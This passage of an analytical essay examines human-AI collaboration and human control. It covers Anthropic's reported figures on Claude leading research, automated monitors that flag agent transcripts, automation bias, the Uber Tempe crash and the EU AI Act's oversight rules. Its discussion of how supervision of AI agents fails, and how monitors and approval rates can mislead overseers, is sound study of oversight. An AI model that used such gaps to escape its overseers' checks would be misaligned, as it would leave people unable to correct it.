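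| Model | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 28.3% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Command R involved the person most often on average, but it did so more often when the distances were equal than when the person was closer, so its choices did not follow the person's advantage. The three stronger models usually gave up a turn when the person had a shorter route and rarely did otherwise. An involvement rate therefore means little unless we also know what the partner could contribute and what the machine could do alone.

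This is good evidence against using the rate as a measure of collaboration, but it can't establish a general link between ability and good allocation, because the study had only four models and four players, who were all authors. Dividing labour well, as the stronger models did, is also less than collaborating. Whenever a model gave away its first turn, it suggested a direction. The model could see the whole maze while the person saw only a small part, and each maze had exactly one path between any two points. The person therefore contributed a better starting position rather than a better idea of where to go. The arrangement resembles the 1987 diagnosis study, in which technicians took measurements for a machine that did the reasoning.

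The dispatcher who knows about a gate shortage can contribute something different, information that the program's map doesn't include. A version of the maze that showed each player passages hidden from the other would test whether the model asks about the passages it can't see and changes its route when it learns about them.

### When Claude "leads"

AI developers have begun to publish their own figures. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the company rated its work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement.

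The two levels just below the top of the scale are AL3 ("collaborates"), where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 ("leads"), where it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. That total includes the 26%, so more than 64% was at AL3 itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, using for the whole total a word that the scale reserves for AL3.

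On this scale, the word "collaborates" does not distinguish between a person who discusses each step with an AI and one who just gives it one instruction after another. If both direct the AI closely, both would be AL3, because the scale measures how much the AI does and how closely a person directs it. The older ten levels of automation had the same limitation.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the evidence came from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic (2026) had used a similar method, asking Claude about anonymised transcripts, including how much autonomy users had given it. A model can read far more records than a human rater, but it may be a poor judge of its own contribution. Written records also underrepresent work that leaves little trace. If an engineer spends an afternoon deciding that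 an experiment isn't worth running, the records may contain only a short message, while an AI's work on the next experiment fills a long log. Human raters with access to the staff could check a sample of the ratings for both problems.

Even a perfectly accurate AL4 rating wouldn't show how much the human contributed. "Supervises" could describe a researcher who reads every result, questions the method and sends the work back twice, or one who glances at the summary and approves it. The high-level prompt could likewise contain an idea that took a month to work out or a request to make the program faster.

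According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. That suggests people were still doing substantial teamwork while their share of the taskwork fell. Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. But the monitors look for unwanted behaviour by the agents rather than judging the quality of research, so these figures don't show how carefully the researchers read the work they approved.

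The Anthropic figure and the finding that humans lead 72% of conversations on Claude.ai don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different people doing different work and use different meanings of "lead". Suppose an engineer writes a one-line request, Claude asks which of two databases to use, and then Claude writes and tests the whole program. This could count as led by the human on the conversation scale, because Claude needed input, and as led by Claude on Epoch's scale, because Claude did most of the task.

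### Recording what passes between the parties

Measuring collaboration by shares of work fails most clearly in the dispatcher's office. In version B, the program might write nine-tenths of the text in the flight plans, because the dispatcher mostly sends short objections. A measure that favoured an even split would rank version A, where the dispatcher and the program each handle twenty flights, above B.

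A better measure would test whether each party's work depends on what the other knows or does. A researcher could give the dispatcher information that the program lacks, such as a shortage of gates, and see whether the routes change. The changes must also suit the information, since an overly accommodating program would change a route after any remark. To test the other direction, the researcher could plant a fault in some of the program's routes and see whether the dispatcher objects. This would also show whether a dispatcher who never changes anything is checking the routes or approving them without checking, which matters because people get into the habit of approving what a machine proposes.

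| Version | Share of planning by the program | Does the dispatcher's news change the program's routes? | Does a planted fault change what the dispatcher does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half | No | No, because the dispatcher never sees those routes |
| B | Perhaps nine-tenths | Yes | Yes |
| C, with careful review and replanning | All | Yes, after the review | Yes |
| C, signed unread | All | No | No |

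Version B and the careful form of version C are grouped together only in the last two columns. The two forms of version C also differ in those columns, although the share of work is the same in both.

The record would also need to show who can raise a problem. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish between the party that starts a task, the one that oversees it and the one that makes the final decision. If only the dispatcher can reopen a route, the program may respond well but never warn anyone about a storm. The record would likewise need to show which party noticed a misunderstanding and which one corrected it.

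Researchers should record the quality of the routes separately and compare it with what the dispatcher and the program each achieve alone. Much of the equipment for this already exists. Ju and Aral's platform stores every message and edit with a timestamp, so an experimenter could give the two partners different information about the same advertisement and follow what each did with it.

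## Humans who are in control in name

Suppose the airline adds a rule to version C that makes the dispatcher legally responsible for the plan. The program still plans all forty routes and the dispatcher still signs the plan. The rule gives the dispatcher no extra time, no extra information about the routes and no new way to change them, but it lets the airline tell a regulator that a human controls its flight planning.

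A human has nominal control when they have the title, duty or button of a controller without the means to change the outcome. To recognise it, we have to separate authority, ability and responsibility, which the phrase "in control" combines. Authority is permission to change or stop the work. Ability is having the knowledge, skill and time to use that permission well. Responsibility is having to answer for the result.

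Suppose the plan arrives half an hour before the airline has to file it. The dispatcher has full responsibility and full authority, because the plan can't take effect unsigned. But if a proper check takes five minutes per route, the dispatcher can check only six of the 40 routes in that time and has to take the other 34 on trust.

People can also lack ability because nobody has told them how the machine works. Hollnagel and Dekker cite the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which software forced the aircraft's nose down. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed, and it had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training. The crew of that flight had the controls and every reason to use them, but did not know what was pushing the nose down.

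### The double bind

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described what happens when a person remains responsible but a machine produces the answers. He imagined a "computer consultant", of a kind developers were then building, that prompts the user for data and offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. Like the technicians in the 1987 diagnosis study, the user gathers data for the machine, but also has to filter out its bad solutions.

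Users formally have the authority to override the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority was real in practice, because people who can only accept or reject the machine's answer tend to do one or the other every time. Some always reject it, and find or invent grounds for calling the machine unreliable. Others never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He called this a responsibility/authority double bind.

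The dispatcher's new legal duty to sign off on the program's routes creates an incentive to approve them all. If the dispatcher moves a flight to the other side of a storm and it arrives late, the dispatcher caused the delay, and the program's original route is on file for comparison. If the dispatcher signs and the flight runs into the storm, the dispatcher is responsible for having approved the route. But the program is right on most evenings, so signing everything will usually look safer.

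When people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over authority and responsibility together, as Woods pointed out. The airline can't do that with a program. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues observe that we hold only people responsible for consequences. Somebody therefore has to answer for the routes, but not necessarily the person who had 45 seconds to look at each.

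A conscientious dispatcher might plan every route independently and compare the results with the machine's. Woods objected that the person and the machine would then duplicate each other's work instead of contributing different things. This duplication may not improve the result either. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

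The computer consultant was hypothetical, and Woods admitted that researchers knew very little about how well people filter someone else's solutions. Researchers have since named one such failure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Some of the pilots in the flight-planning experiment did this when they accepted a poor route. Woods also drew on mathematical models in which a machine and then a person judge the same situation. In these models, the pair can do better or worse than the machine alone, and the machine's output is more useful as evidence for the person's own decision than as a solution to accept or reject.

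### Too early or too late

The dispatcher could save time by not checking everything. Under management by exception, the machine handles ordinary cases and a person handles only unusual ones. Frederick Taylor recommended the principle to factory managers in 1911. Anthropic does something similar when automated monitors check its AI agents and pass only the most serious cases to people.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examined a plan for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so the researchers gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the proposed rules and a static picture of a future radar display, and asked them to deal with an incident. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one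 aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported starting a climb, and nobody could now tell its altitude.

One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. Others protested that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space the aircraft needed. Someone proposed that every pilot announce each manoeuvre beforehand, but a controller busy with the emergency would have no attention for the messages. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft could bring them into conflict with those behind. A general warning would not help much, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything.

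Dekker and Woods found that when an air traffic controller steps in limits what the controller can do. Early on, it isn't clear which aircraft the problem will affect, so the controller has to restrict many of them, which slows traffic and annoys pilots. Later, the evidence is better, but the situation is getting worse and the controller only has time to give detailed instructions to a few aircraft. Experience may not teach controllers the right moment to step in, because those who step in early never find out whether the trouble would have come.

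An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma. Whoever sets its threshold has to choose in advance between too early and too late, without knowing the situation. The machine also does everything before the alarm and the person does everything after it, so they never handle the problem together. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that reports growing difficulty early, as a human pilot would with ice on the wing, so that the supervisor can ask about it before having to take over.

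Six people with a static display and no time limit can't show how often controllers would fail in such a system. They were also new to its rules, although Dekker and Woods argue that training could not remove the dilemma. Having no time limit probably made the task easier than it would be in a control room, yet the group still couldn't agree on what to do.

### Why monitoring gets harder as machines improve

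A supervisor has to be paying attention to decide when to step in. Citing vigilance experiments that go back to 1950, Bainbridge held that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

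Taking over from automation is also hard because skills fade without use and an operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A person who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so an operator with little recent practice needs more skill than usual.

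Bainbridge thought it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them. Engineers install the computer because it takes more factors into account and decides faster than a person can. The person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

These problems get worse as the machine improves, because rare failures give the operator less practice and less reason to look. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, extend the point to language models, whose false statements become more convincing and harder to spot as the models get stronger. They conclude that people can't supervise an AI that processes more data than people can, by methods people don't understand. That is too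 sweeping, and they offer no experiment to support it. A dispatcher doesn't have to follow the program's calculations to notice that it has sent a flight to an airport with no free gates. But the conclusion is reasonable for errors that show up only in data the dispatcher can't see.

An AI agent that asks permission before each action gives its user the dispatcher's job, one action at a time. The share of requests that users approve is weak evidence of how well they supervise the agent. If its requests are almost always sensible, a user who reads all of them and a user who reads none will both approve nearly everything. The rate of interruptions is ambiguous too, since a user who often stops the agent may be unusually attentive or may just have a bad agent. To interpret either rate, a researcher would need to know which requests were mistakes and how many of those the users caught.

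### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

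| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
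| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its path and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Takes the steering wheel |
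| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified that object, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

They had also worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. So in an emergency the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert her when that second began. After the second had passed, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. An operator who waited for the alert would have heard it when the car was about three and a half metres from Herzberg.

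The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

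The operator could have taken control at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a knob. Herzberg becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

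This operator was inattentive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, nearly 11 minutes out of 31.5. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said that the phone streaming the show was on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone.

Her control was therefore more than nominal. She had the authority to take over, a working brake and probably enough time, but little in the job kept her attention on the road. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, while its rival Cruise used two. Uber could review its operators' behaviour, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. The agency described her long distraction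 as a typical effect of automation complacency.

Bradshaw and colleagues use "over-trust" to mean allowing a machine more freedom than its competence in the situation justifies. Uber let its car drive at 45 mph at night on a road where people sometimes crossed between junctions, although the car was not competent to do so. Uber relied on the operator to compensate.

### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

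NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that in the criminal case, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, and that a crash was bound to happen once the company put her in the car without a second employee.

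In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that when the system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

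The Tempe crash fits the description only in part. Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people would sit in it and how closely to watch them, yet only the operator faced criminal charges. But she could probably have prevented the crash, and she chose to look at a phone. Uber also faced consequences, as the investigators criticised it at length and the governor of Arizona barred it from further tests there.

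A clearer case would be an operator who kept her eyes on the road, trusted the car to warn her of trouble, and got a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber could have blamed her in the same words, because taking over would have been her job too. Similarly, the dispatcher who signs for forty routes in half an hour is answerable for a bad route, whether or not anyone could have found the fault in the 45 seconds spent on each.

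### Rules for meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for genuine human control over a machine that acts by itself. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

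Uber's car failed the tracking condition, because everyone involved had good reason to want it to brake for a pedestrian. Tracing is harder to judge. The engineers knew how the car would brake, and the operator had three weeks of training. Tracing would be weak if nobody at Uber understood both the car's behaviour in an emergency and the likely behaviour of a lone operator after months of uneventful driving.

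The proposal has the advantage of considering people other than the operator. A machine can be under human control while nobody touches it, provided that its designers built it to act on the right reasons. But people's reasons often conflict. The airline wants to save fuel and the dispatcher wants a wide margin around the storm, and the tracking condition doesn't determine which of them the program should follow. It also doesn't specify how many seconds of warning an operator needs.

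Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard that output, and intervene or stop the system. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

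The article requires more than a person's presence, because that person must have ability as well as authority. Its provision on automation bias is its weakest part, because if Bainbridge is right about vigilance, people's attention will drift even when they know it will.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies ask for, so the policies do harm by making it look legitimate to use a faulty algorithm. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official if something goes wrong. Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it.

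The Tempe crash gives this argument some support. Uber's system left emergency braking to the operator when the system could not prevent a crash. Putting that car on a public road would have been much harder to defend without someone in the driver's seat.

One objection to Green's demand is that it could keep out programs that outperform people even without proper supervision. Version C might produce safer routes than any dispatcher. If so, the airline can defend the program by publishing its record, without claiming that a dispatcher checks every route.

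### A test for real control

None of these rules specifies how to find out whether a particular person controls a particular machine. The conditions for joint activity help here, because a person needs many of the same things to control a machine as to work with a partner. They suggest four questions:

1. Can the person see what the machine is doing, and the facts that bear on it?
2. Can the person predict what it will do next, including when it will need help?
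3. Can the person redirect it in time?
4. Does the machine respond in a way that suits the instruction?

The third question can be made more exact. The time available runs from the first sign that the person could notice to the last moment when a change would still help. Control is real only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) + t(machine responds) < t(available).

An operator in Tempe who relied on the car's alert would have had 0.2 seconds to react, which is too short for anyone. An operator watching the road would have had at least the two seconds shown on the video, and probably much more. Whoever measures these times should test ordinary operators near the end of an ordinary shift, because an engineer expecting a fault will notice it sooner.

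Version C does badly on the test. An airline could redesign it without giving the planning back to the dispatcher. In the morning, the dispatcher would enter information the program cannot get, such as the gate shortage. The program would then send its routes in batches through the afternoon and mark those with a doubtful forecast or a close alternative. If it marked eight, the dispatcher would need two hours to review them at fifteen minutes each.

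For those eight routes, the airline could follow Zinsli and colleagues, who recommend that designers decide the person's role before designing any screens and check that the person will keep using and learning the skills the role requires. In their invented example, an engineer at a heating company thinks of several possible systems and the AI gives the arguments for and against each. Similarly, the dispatcher would propose two or three ways around the storm before seeing the program's choice, and the program would list the evidence on each.

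| Question | Uber's car | Version C | Version C, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | The road, but not the system's confusion about Herzberg | Finished routes without reasons | Routes with reasons, and marks on the doubtful ones |
| Predict | Not from anything the car showed her before the alert | No, because the program shows nothing until the plan is finished | Mostly, because the drafts arrive in batches |
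| Redirect in time | Probably, if she was watching the road | Six routes of forty at most | The eight marked routes, and a few others |
| Machine responds | Yes, it gave up control at once | It only accepts or lacks a signature | It replans the route and keeps the new constraint |

In the redesigned version, the dispatcher could still miss problems in the 32 unmarked routes, because the program can mark only the problems it has data about. The dispatcher is again managing by exception and depends on someone else's threshold. Reading a random sample of unmarked routes each day would help. If the airline also plants errors to keep the dispatcher alert, doing so occasionally would do less damage than doing so regularly. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators then stop trusting it.

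Legal responsibility should be divided the same way. The dispatcher can fairly be held responsible for the eight routes and for the information entered that morning. It makes more sense to hold the airline responsible for a hidden fault in one of the other 32, because the airline chose the program and decided how much time to allow for checking.

### The emergency stop

A factory worker can stop a conveyor belt at once by pressing a red button. The worker has real control over the belt, but nobody would say that the two collaborate.

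That is right, and it shows that control doesn't require collaboration. Someone can also collaborate without having control, as a junior dispatcher does when arguing over every route with a senior one who always makes the final decision. The red button passes the test easily, because the worker can see the danger, has only one instruction to give, and knows how the belt will respond.

Bainbridge recommended that a process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. Few systems are as easy to stop as a conveyor belt, though, and an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she insisted on a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. By the same reasoning, Uber's car should have braked by itself when it predicted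 the collision. Uber has since changed the system so that it brakes as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only reduce the force of an impact.

The dispatcher has an emergency stop too, since refusing to sign keeps a bad plan from taking effect. But refusing holds up all forty flights and gives the program no information about what was wrong. To get one route changed, the dispatcher has to explain the objection in a form the program can use, look at the new route, and perhaps object again. This kind of control needs much the same exchange as version B.
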